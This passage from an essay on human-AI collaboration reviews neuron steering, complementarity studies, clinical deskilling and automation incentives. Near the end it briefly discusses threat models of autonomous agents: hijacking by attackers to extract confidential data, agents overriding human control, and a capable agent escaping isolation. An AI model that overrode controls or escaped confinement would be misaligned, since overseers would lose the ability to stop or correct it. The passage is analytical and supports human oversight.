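A user who wants to correct the model halfway through an answer has to find the neurons that matter in this case, and there are usually many. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activity at each step with only a 2.9 per cent rise in the model's loss. But this left 320 neurons in each layer for every token, or 160,000 values per layer for a page of 500 tokens.

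The problem is worse in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number it had to keep per token rose about twentyfold.

For narrow tasks, the number of neurons involved can be manageable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. When the task was to work out which state a city is in and then name that state's capital, small sets of neurons represented individual steps, and changing them changed the answer. This is close to what strong symbiosis needs, because the city's state is a concept that anyone can check.

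Facts are harder to change. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent something related to the fact. A user who switched off one neuron for a mistaken belief might therefore see no difference. Groups of neurons may be easier to work with. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) built features from neurons that are active together, and these steered models better than features from sparse autoencoders.

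Software can search for the neurons on a person's behalf. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons by their descriptions and effects. Steering a model's behaviour with the chosen neurons worked about as well as methods that need training. A user could then say in ordinary words what was wrong and let an agent make the change. However, the agent might misunderstand, and the user would have no easy way to check which neurons it had altered.

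It would often be simpler to correct the model in conversation. Someone whose tailor's page ends up under "litigation" can type "I meant the clothes". Access to neurons becomes more valuable when the model's words are a poor guide to how it reaches its answers, which is increasingly the case. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain whole networks and towards uses such as monitoring models for misbehaviour. Those tools are mainly for people who check models, and someone using a model to finish a task needs something different.

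Reading neurons does not reduce the model's accuracy, and AI agents can do much of the work. Information can flow both ways between person and model, at least for researchers with access to the model's internal numbers, but the model runs just as well if nobody looks. A user still lacks something like the concept layer in Koh and colleagues' networks, with a few named quantities that matter in the case at hand. Descriptions of neurons could supply the names. Before showing the quantities to anyone, a designer would need to change each one and check that the answer changes as its name suggests.

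## Whether people and AI together beat AI alone

A person who can read and change a network's concepts will improve its answers only if enough of the changes are right. Hardly any changes were wrong in Koh and colleagues' simulated tests, but real users make mistakes and sometimes overrule a machine that had the right answer. Veres's fourth premise, that people and machines together achieve what neither achieves alone, can therefore fail even when both are good at the task.

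There are two standards for judging a pair. If S is the average score on a task, they are:

Augmentation: S(pair) > S(person)

Complementarity: S(pair) > S(person) and S(pair) > S(machine)

Someone who copies every answer from a better machine achieves augmentation, but the machine would have done just as well alone, so only complementarity supports Veres's premise.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that a pair can meet this standard even if it is usually wrong, as long as each partner alone is even worse. A pair can also meet it by gaining a fraction of a per cent after hours of extra work. Nobody can check for complementarity while making a decision, because the check requires knowing the right answers. They suggest treating past complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable,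 and reporting the time and other resources the gain required.

### How much two sets of errors allow

Suppose a person gets 70 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right and a machine gets 80. If the pair always chooses one of their two answers, the best possible result depends on how often both are wrong:

ceiling = 1 − P(both wrong)

If the person's and the machine's errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 per cent of the questions, and a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would reach 94 per cent. If the person is right only where the machine is also right, the person can't correct any of the machine's errors, and the pair can't exceed 80 per cent.

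| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Person right only where the machine is |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 70 |
| Only the person right | 14 | 0 |
| Only the machine right | 24 | 10 |
| Neither right | 6 | 20 |
| Ceiling | 94 | 80 |

The person is equally accurate in both columns. A less accurate person can even be the better partner if they get different questions wrong than the machine does.

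Reaching 94 would mean settling every disagreement correctly. If their errors are independent, the person and the machine disagree on 38 questions, and the machine is right on 24 of them. A person who always defers to the machine scores 56 + 24 = 80, the same as the machine alone. Settling disagreements by coin toss would give about 75. To beat the machine, the person has to pick the right answer in more than 24 of the 38 disagreements, or 63 per cent. Picking correctly in 70 per cent of them would bring the pair to about 83, still far below 94.

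It is harder for a person to improve on a more accurate machine. If the machine were right 95 per cent of the time and the errors were still independent, the person would have to resolve more than 89 per cent of the disagreements with it correctly to do better than the machine alone.

### Doctors who saw the machine's answer

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out exact conditions for complementarity. In the simplest case, the pair never departs from an answer that both partners gave. It then beats the machine only if

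times the person rightly overrules the machine > times the person wrongly overrules it

and it beats the person only if

times the person rightly gives way > times the person wrongly gives way.

If the pair sometimes abandons an answer that both partners gave, the margin in each condition has to be larger than the net number of right answers it loses by doing so.

Campagner and colleagues applied these conditions to seven clinical studies. In each study, doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The AI was a real tool in the spinal X-ray and colorectal studies and was simulated in the others. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, shows how often the doctor's first answer or the AI's answer was right.

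| Study | Doctor's first answer | AI | Doctor's final answer | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 95% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 80% |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 93% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 90% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 95% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 95% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 87% |

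In three of the seven studies, the doctors' final answers were better than both their first answers and the AI's. In all three, the doctors were at first slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, seeing the AI's answer helped the doctors, but they would have done even better by copying it.

The knee study is very close to the worked example, with accuracies of 76 and 80 per cent and a ceiling of 95 per cent, but the radiologists finished at 77 per cent. They overruled the AI rightly 202 times and wrongly 238 times. They settled 49 per cent of their disagreements with the AI correctly, about the same as chance, while doctors in the colorectal study settled 69 per cent correctly.

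Campagner and colleagues describe the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their counts suggest that the doctors in those four studies gave the AI too little weight, perhaps because they had already committed themselves to a diagnosis. Doctors who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 85 to 91 per cent of the time, while doctors who were wrong when the AI was right switched only 16 to 41 per cent of the time.

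People can also give a machine too much weight. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews a mammography study in which radiologists received wrong suggestions from a supposed AI. Their accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. Designers therefore can't fix the problem just by encouraging people to trust the machine more, or to trust it less.

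### The average over many experiments

The broadest early evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

The experiments scored performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to a common measure, Hedges' g:

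g = (mean score of the pair − mean score of the comparison) / standard deviation

They also applied a small correction for experiments with few participants. The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. If it is 10 points on a test, a g of 0.5 means the pairs scored 5 points higher on average, and a negative g means they scored lower.

On average, pairs of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Pairs beat both partners alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

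Two of the tasks came from researchers who used the same design and participant pool and an equally accurate AI for both. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55, 73 and 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong, so someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for judging the AI's answer.

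The type of task mattered too. Pairs did worse than the better partner alone when they had to choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). Such tasks made up about 85 per cent of the results. When pairs created something, such as a text or an image, they did slightly better than the better partner alone (g = 0.19), but there were too few results to be sure the gain was real.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding the papers, reading them and extracting the numbers.

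| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 370 | 1,955 |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Pair compared with people alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better partner | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |
| Results used for that comparison | 370 | 171 |

The two sets of papers hardly overlap, but both find that generative AI usually helps people, and that people using it do worse than whichever of the two does better alone. The figures don't show that this shortfall is growing, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap a good deal (−0.39 to −0.07 in 2024 and −0.52 to −0.18 in 2026), and leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the 2026 shortfall to −0.20.

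Less than 9 per cent of the results in the update include a test of the AI alone, so the rest can show augmentation but not complementarity. Margondai and colleagues describe a trial in which physicians who used GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 per cent for those who did not. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so the physicians were failing to benefit from a system that was much better than they were. Without the test of GPT-4 alone, it might have seemed to be of little use for diagnosis.

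The comparison is slightly unfair to human-AI pairs, because researchers identify the better partner from the experiment's own results, and part of that partner's lead may be luck. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, so results for the newest models arrive late. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. An auditing agent built on a different company's model agreed with 83 per cent of the decisions about which papers to include, and found no wrong numbers in its own sample of 30.

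### Large differences between experiments

The statistic I² estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. For the comparison with the better partner, it was 97.7 per cent in 2024 and 93.8 per cent in 2026. Some ways of combining people and AI therefore work much better than others, and a designer can't tell from the average result how a particular one will do.

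Dividing the work may be one of the better ways to combine people and AI. In the 2026 update, pairs did better relative to the stronger partner alone when people and AI handled different parts of the task (p = 0.031). If dividing the work made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about 3 times in 100. But Vaccaro and colleagues, who call the analysis exploratory, looked at many features of the experiments without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so a few such results could well be due to chance. Researchers may also choose to divide the work on tasks that already suit a pair.

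The earlier evidence is even thinner, because only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned parts of the task to each partner in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain.

### Taking advice and sharing a computation

In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Usually the person and the AI had each worked out a complete answer, so the symbiosis was weak.

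Ferrario and colleagues distinguish choosing between two answers from exchanging information, which can lead to an answer that neither partner would have given alone. The 94 per cent ceiling in the worked example applies only to choosing. In the mammogram example, the program's answer was 7.8 per cent, and a doctor who is bad at the arithmetic might guess 75 per cent. But if the doctor enters the patient's higher base rate, the program gets about 31 per cent, which no rule for choosing between the first two answers could have produced.

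The meta-analyses would miss the clearest cases of strong symbiosis. Vaccaro and colleagues could compare a human-AI pair with the better partner only if the experiment had tested each one alone, and they acknowledge that this excludes tasks that one partner cannot perform without the other. It would therefore exclude any design that fully passed the dependence test.

We can therefore infer little about strong symbiosis from the poor average, but Veres's premise is still unsupported. Neither LexiTags nor Cocoa has shown that its users get better results than the software could get alone. Some of the difficulties would also arise in strong symbiosis. A person who can edit a machine's intermediate steps can also replace a right step with a wrong one, and this is likely to happen more often as the machine gets stronger.

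A direct test would give the same task to four groups: people alone, AI alone, people who see the AI's finished answer, and people who can change its intermediate steps. If the last group did best, this would be good evidence for sharing the computation. The AI would have to be able to attempt the task alone, even if it had to guess at the missing information.

### Confidence that separates right from wrong

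A machine can make disagreements easier to settle by showing how confident it is in each answer. The 2024 meta-analysis found that showing confidence made no significant difference on average, but this may be because confidence scores vary so much in quality.

Confidence is well calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) reports that better calibration has improved joint performance on a variety of tasks, though some studies found exceptions. But calibration alone is not enough. A machine that is right 66 per cent of the time and always reports 66 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the person decide which answers to reject.

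Li and Steyvers therefore studied a different quality, metacognitive sensitivity. They measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means they do so perfectly.

In the paper's experiment, 110 people watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was the most common. They then saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, and could change their own answer. Each person did this 100 times with one of five assistants, and saw the right answer after each round.

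| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's sensitivity | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The first four assistants were equally accurate, yet joint accuracy rose from 67 to 78 per cent as their confidence became more informative. The fifth was wrong much more often, but people did as well with it as with the best of the first four. If the errors were independent, the highest possible joint accuracy in the last two rows would be about 84 and 81 per cent, so these participants were choosing between the two answers very well.

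The conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers had set the assistants' confidence scores, and a sensitivity of 0.99 is close to perfect. They found that sensitivity varied widely among real language models. Participants also learned the right answer immediately, so they could work out how far to trust the scores, whereas a doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right.

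If a machine's confidence is this informative, the person may not need to settle disagreements. The machine could send the person only its uncertain cases, as the classifier did when it met the joint accuracy test without being a strong symbiosis.

### Chess teams since 2005

For years, chess was the favourite example of people and computers together beating a computer alone. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that people could enter with any computers they liked. Several grandmasters took part with powerful machines, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three computers. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, credited their skill at getting the programs to look very deeply into particular positions. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process was better than a strong computer alone.

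This was closer to strong symbiosis than most of the later experiments. The amateurs decided what the programs should examine next, so they changed the computation before it was finished instead of only accepting or rejecting the programs' moves. But a single tournament is weak evidence, because chance plays a part in who wins.

The writer Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* that in a 2014 freestyle tournament, teams of people and programs won 53 games and programs alone won 42. The teams still seemed to be ahead, but we can't tell how large their advantage was, or whether they had one, without knowing how many games each side played.

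Chess programs have become much stronger since then. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) mentions chess as a game in which AI can defeat the best human players. A weaker partner can still help if they know when the stronger one is wrong, but the best programs now make so few serious mistakes that a person has little left to correct. Even the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas initially chose its move in only a quarter of the puzzles, though the researchers had picked positions that were hard to understand.

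Correspondence chess gives some idea of how well human-computer teams play today. Players have days to think about each move and may use programs, yet nearly all games between the leading players end in draws. Human guidance seldom produces a win against an opponent with equally good software. Programs have also become better at selecting which lines to search deeply, which was the amateurs' main contribution in 2005. Human-computer teams have probably lost most, and perhaps all, of their advantage over the best programs.

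### An algorithm whose main ideas came from AI

In research on algorithms, a similar change took little more than a year. Willison (2025) quotes a September 2025 post in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described how GPT-5 helped him with a proof. Aaronson explained to the model why its first suggestion was wrong, and after a few more rounds it produced something better. The expert's corrections were essential at that stage. Aaronson thought AI could help experts who were stuck, but almost certainly couldn't write a whole paper that was correct and good.

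*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, November 2026) solved a problem that University of Alberta lecture notes still listed as open in autumn 2025. Suppose a company can lay cables between certain pairs of towns, at a different cost for each pair. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that connects all the towns. An algorithm takes linear time if the number of steps grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

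Khanna and colleagues' algorithm makes no random choices, unlike an earlier one that takes linear time on average. At one stage, the earlier algorithm keeps a random half of the possible cables. The lecture notes explain that a fixed rule for choosing the half could keep all the bad ones.

Aaronson quoted the paper's statement about AI in a November 2026 post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Khanna and colleagues wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

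Whether this is complementarity depends on the aim. If the aim is to find a correct algorithm, the model may have done it without the researchers. Checking a correct proof makes other people more confident in it but doesn't make it more correct, and the statement doesn't mention any mistakes the researchers had to fix. If the aim is a paper that other researchers can understand and build on, the researchers could well have improved on the model's version by simplifying and clarifying it. People have an advantage here because they know from experience what confuses a human reader. But nobody has reported comparing the two versions, and another model might have simplified the proof equally well.

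Software can already do some of the verifying. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on a related shortest-route problem, comes with files for the proof assistant Lean, but people still need to check that the formal statements match the intended claims.

Some researchers still develop ideas jointly with a model. In *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), a paper on finding nearly minimal spanning trees with many computers working at once, the researchers write that they developed the ideas behind two theorems through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra and then verified everything themselves. This sounds more like a symbiosis than Khanna and colleagues' account does, but the acknowledgement doesn't separate the researchers' ideas from the model's, so we can't tell whether the model could have produced the ideas without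 the discussions.

In both cases the researchers may also have contributed by choosing the problem, since they know what they want an algorithm for. To measure what their editing added, someone could plant the same error in the model's original proof and in the edited version, give each to a different group of computer scientists, and see which group finds the error sooner.

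## Dependence, skill and the pull towards full automation

A person can correct a machine's intermediate steps only if they know enough to notice what is wrong. Strong symbiosis therefore needs people to keep that ability for as long as the system is in use. If they lose it by working with the machine, they can no longer make the corrections the design depends on.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

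In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. The clinics used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction.

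The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI assistance become less focused and less motivated without it.

The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the patients could have differed in other ways. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. A loss of unaided skill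 alone would not explain that gap, though it could be due to chance. Margondai and colleagues add that the doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of skill.

Two other studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent of examinations in the three phases. The estimate is consistent with a small decline but not with one as large as in Poland, though the two studies counted different kinds of growth. The AI had not measurably helped these doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it. It did help inexperienced doctors while they were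 using it, and they performed no worse afterwards than at the start.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) compared 4,712 colonoscopies at one centre over three years, half of them done with AI. Detection without AI did not fall. The Polish result is therefore weak evidence that experts lose their unaided skill, though it is still a reason to keep measuring it.

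### Learning with help

Beginners face a different risk, because they may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a code library none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the quiz and had not completed the tasks significantly faster.

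The biggest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to correct a machine's work. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
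| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

People who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything and scored 26 percentage points higher. The groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the higher scores may reflect the keenest learners asking better questions.

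A larger experiment found a similar pattern. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), 585 people solved fraction problems, about half of them with an assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group got 71 per cent right and the others 77 per cent. People who had mostly asked for answers got 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints got 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done equally well on a test beforehand, but again participants had chosen how to use the assistant. The session also lasted only about 15 minutes, so the result may reflect lost practice or lost patience more than lost ability.

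*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people used a simulated assistant more when requests cost less. Those who used it did worse once it was removed.

Strong symbiosis might protect skill better than a system that supplies finished answers, because the person keeps doing part of the work. But they practise only the part the design leaves them. If a language model filled in the word senses in LexiTags and users corrected a few, they would still know what "suit" means, because people interpret words all day. A radiologist who saw only the X-rays that were difficult for a network would lose much more practice. Margondai and colleagues describe a similar pattern in aviation, where automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of a situation and work out what had failed.

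Tools don't always weaken people's skills. Margondai and colleagues also cite two reviews of classroom studies in which calculators improved students' problem-solving. A designer who is unsure of a tool's effect could hide the machine's assessment in some cases until the person has given their own. This takes extra time, but it gives the person practice and shows whether their skill is slipping.

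### From partnership to parasitism

In *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025) describe how using a chatbot could come to resemble a parasitic relationship, in which one organism gains at the other's expense. A person can find something out from the world, which takes effort, or ask the chatbot, which is easier but less reliable. The more they ask, the worse they get at finding things out, so doing it takes more effort and they ask even more, until eventually they can hardly manage without the chatbot. Meanwhile, the system collects information from their prompts.

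Their model is a game between a user, a machine and the user's surroundings, each of which is in one of two states in every round. For the user, the states are good and poor knowledge of the task. The probability that the user has good knowledge in the next round is

P(good knowledge) = σ(w₀ + w₁s + w₂o + w₃e + w₄so)

Here, s is the user's current knowledge, o is the machine's reply and e is the state of the surroundings. The weights determine how much each one matters, and σ turns the total into a probability. A simulated user learns by trial and error which prompts get the best results.

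Hu-Bolz and Stovold then measure transfer entropy, which is how much one player's past helps predict another player's next state once the second player's own past is taken into account. In the case they call parasitic, the user strongly affects the machine but the machine hardly affects the user, so nearly all the information flows from user to machine.

This differs from the spiral Hu-Bolz and Stovold began with, because a user whom the machine hardly affects isn't relying on it. The weights also stay the same throughout each simulation, so the user can't gradually lose the ability to work without the machine. Hu-Bolz and Stovold have not yet fitted the model to data from real people. The model gives researchers a way to measure a one-sided exchange, but no evidence that partnerships tend to become one-sided.

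A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how the spiral could work. Someone who regularly practises a task needs four minutes to work out an answer, and would need five to ask a machine and check its reply, so they work alone. A better machine cuts the five minutes to three, and they start asking it. After a year without practice, they would need eight minutes alone. If the machine then gets worse and asking takes five minutes again, they will keep asking, even though each answer now takes a minute longer than it did before the better machine arrived. How likely this is depends on how quickly the skill fades, and the colonoscopy studies suggest that some expert skills fade slowly, if at all.

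### When to wait for a person

Even a highly skilled person is slow compared with software, so as the software gets faster, waiting for the person takes up a larger share of the total time. A program with ten steps of three seconds each finishes in half a minute. If one of those steps waits two minutes for a person, the whole task takes almost two and a half minutes, and doubling the speed of the other nine steps saves only 13.5 seconds.

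The wait is worth paying for if

fall in the chance of an error × cost of an error > cost of the person's time and the delay

Suppose a check costs £5 and halves the chance of a wrong payment from 4 to 2 per cent. If a wrong payment costs £1,000, the check saves £20 on average and is worth doing. If a wrong payment costs £100, the check saves only £2, which is less than it costs. The same happens if better software cuts the chance of an error before the check to 0.4 per cent, because halving that saves only £2 even when each error costs £1,000. If the person overrules the machine wrongly more often than rightly, the check adds errors as well as costing money.

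Waiting for a person makes most sense before a step that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file, or when only that person has the missing information. A car's automatic emergency brake, by contrast, can't wait for the driver's approval.

Designers can often shorten the wait by putting the questions at the start, or by letting the program continue with its best guess and redo the later steps if the person disagrees. Continuing on a guess is safe only while the steps can be undone.

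### Company A and Company B

The cost of staff gives businesses a reason to remove people even when people and machines work well together. Veres thought that exaggerated claims about AI added to this pressure. In his example, Company A sells a fully automatic product for managing unstructured data, such as documents and emails. Company B then struggles to develop a product that shares the work between person and machine, even if it would be more effective. If customers believe that a machine can do the job just as a person can, they would see no reason to buy a product that still needs a person.

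The example assumes that Company B's product is better, which a customer would need to find out. Veres offered no comparison of real products, and the average performance of human-AI pairs gives no reason to assume it. Which product is better also depends on how the customer weighs mistakes against staff time. Suppose that, for every 1,000 documents, A's product makes 50 mistakes and B's makes 30 but needs ten hours of staff time. A law firm might pay for ten hours of work to avoid 20 mistakes, while a shop sorting old invoices would sensibly choose A. Poor sales for B would therefore not prove that publicity had misled anyone. If customers are misjudging the products, B's best response is to offer a trial on their own documents that counts both mistakes and staff time.

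The economist Erik Brynjolfsson described another pull towards automation in *The Turing Trap* (2022). He thinks that engineers, executives and politicians all have too much incentive to automate, partly because the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital. A machine that imitates workers can replace them, which weakens their bargaining power and concentrates wealth and power among those who control the machines. The trap is that people who have lost their power have no way to improve their position. If a machine instead helps people do new things, they remain indispensable and can insist on a share of the gains.

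The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson made similar proposals in *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023). They would make taxes on employing people and on owning equipment or software more equal, and spend more public money on research into technology that complements workers.

A fair trial of the products could solve the problem Veres describes, in which customers buy the wrong product for their own purposes. It could not solve the problem Brynjolfsson describes, in which customers may buy the right product for themselves but their choice harms other people. In Brynjolfsson's argument, interdependence also has a value unrelated to accuracy, because workers have bargaining power only while somebody needs them. But Company B can't create that power by adding an unnecessary human step, because a competitor will leave the step out unless a law or contract requires it.

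### Reasons that do not depend on ability

The argument that people should do what machines do badly holds only during Licklider's interim. Other reasons for involving people would remain even if machines surpassed them at every task, because people should set the goals and be able to stop a system that is doing harm, and someone should answer for the results.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make a case of this kind. They define an AI agent as software that makes its own plans in circumstances its builders can't fully predict, and they rank agents by how much the AI model controls. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Further up, the model decides which path the program takes, how to use tools, and whether to continue. At the top, it writes and runs new code.

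Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people grow as users give up control. An early mistake can affect many later steps. An attacker who hijacks an agent can extract confidential information and use it to steal money or find more victims. They accept that autonomy also makes agents more useful, but prefer systems that keep some human control. They oppose developing agents "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints", because such agents might override human control.

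The best reply is that a system can do a great deal by itself and still be under human control. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) describes the view of computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who treats automation and human control as two separate scales and wants systems to be high on both. A digital camera measures the light and steadies the image automatically, but the photographer still controls the picture. An agent that writes and runs code on an isolated computer may be less dangerous than a simpler one with access to a bank account. Designers could therefore limit what an agent can reach and make it easy to stop, without having a person take part in its work.

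This reply is a convincing criticism of the scale, which puts every agent that writes and runs code at the top, however tightly its builders confine it. It is a less convincing answer to the narrower objection to agents that act beyond their constraints, because isolation protects people only if it holds, and a more capable agent may be better at escaping.

Neither side's position requires strong symbiosis. An automatic system can work within limits people set, pause for approval before a serious action and shut down on command, and none of this involves sharing a computation.

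The best argument for closer interaction between people and machines is that people often discover what they want by seeing partial results, as the strategists did when they used IBM's prototype to choose companies. Even a more capable machine would have to show them those results and let them change direction, unless they already knew what they wanted and could say so at the start.

Accountability usually requires less than a shared representation. A bank can answer for an automatic payment system by testing it, keeping records and compensating customers for mistakes, without a clerk handling each payment. Adding a clerk can make matters worse, because the clerk may take the blame for a system they can barely control. Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". The case for a shared representation is stronger when one professional is personally responsible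 for a decision, such as a doctor making a diagnosis. It is unfair to hold the doctor responsible for reasoning they could neither read nor change.

Stopping a system requires a switch and someone who can tell when to use it. Interdependence can make this harder, because people who can no longer do the work themselves may have the right to stop the machine but be unable to manage without it. For example, a clinic can turn off a faulty system for detecting growths and carry on only if its doctors can still find them without it. It can therefore be worth keeping people in practice even at tasks the machine does better.
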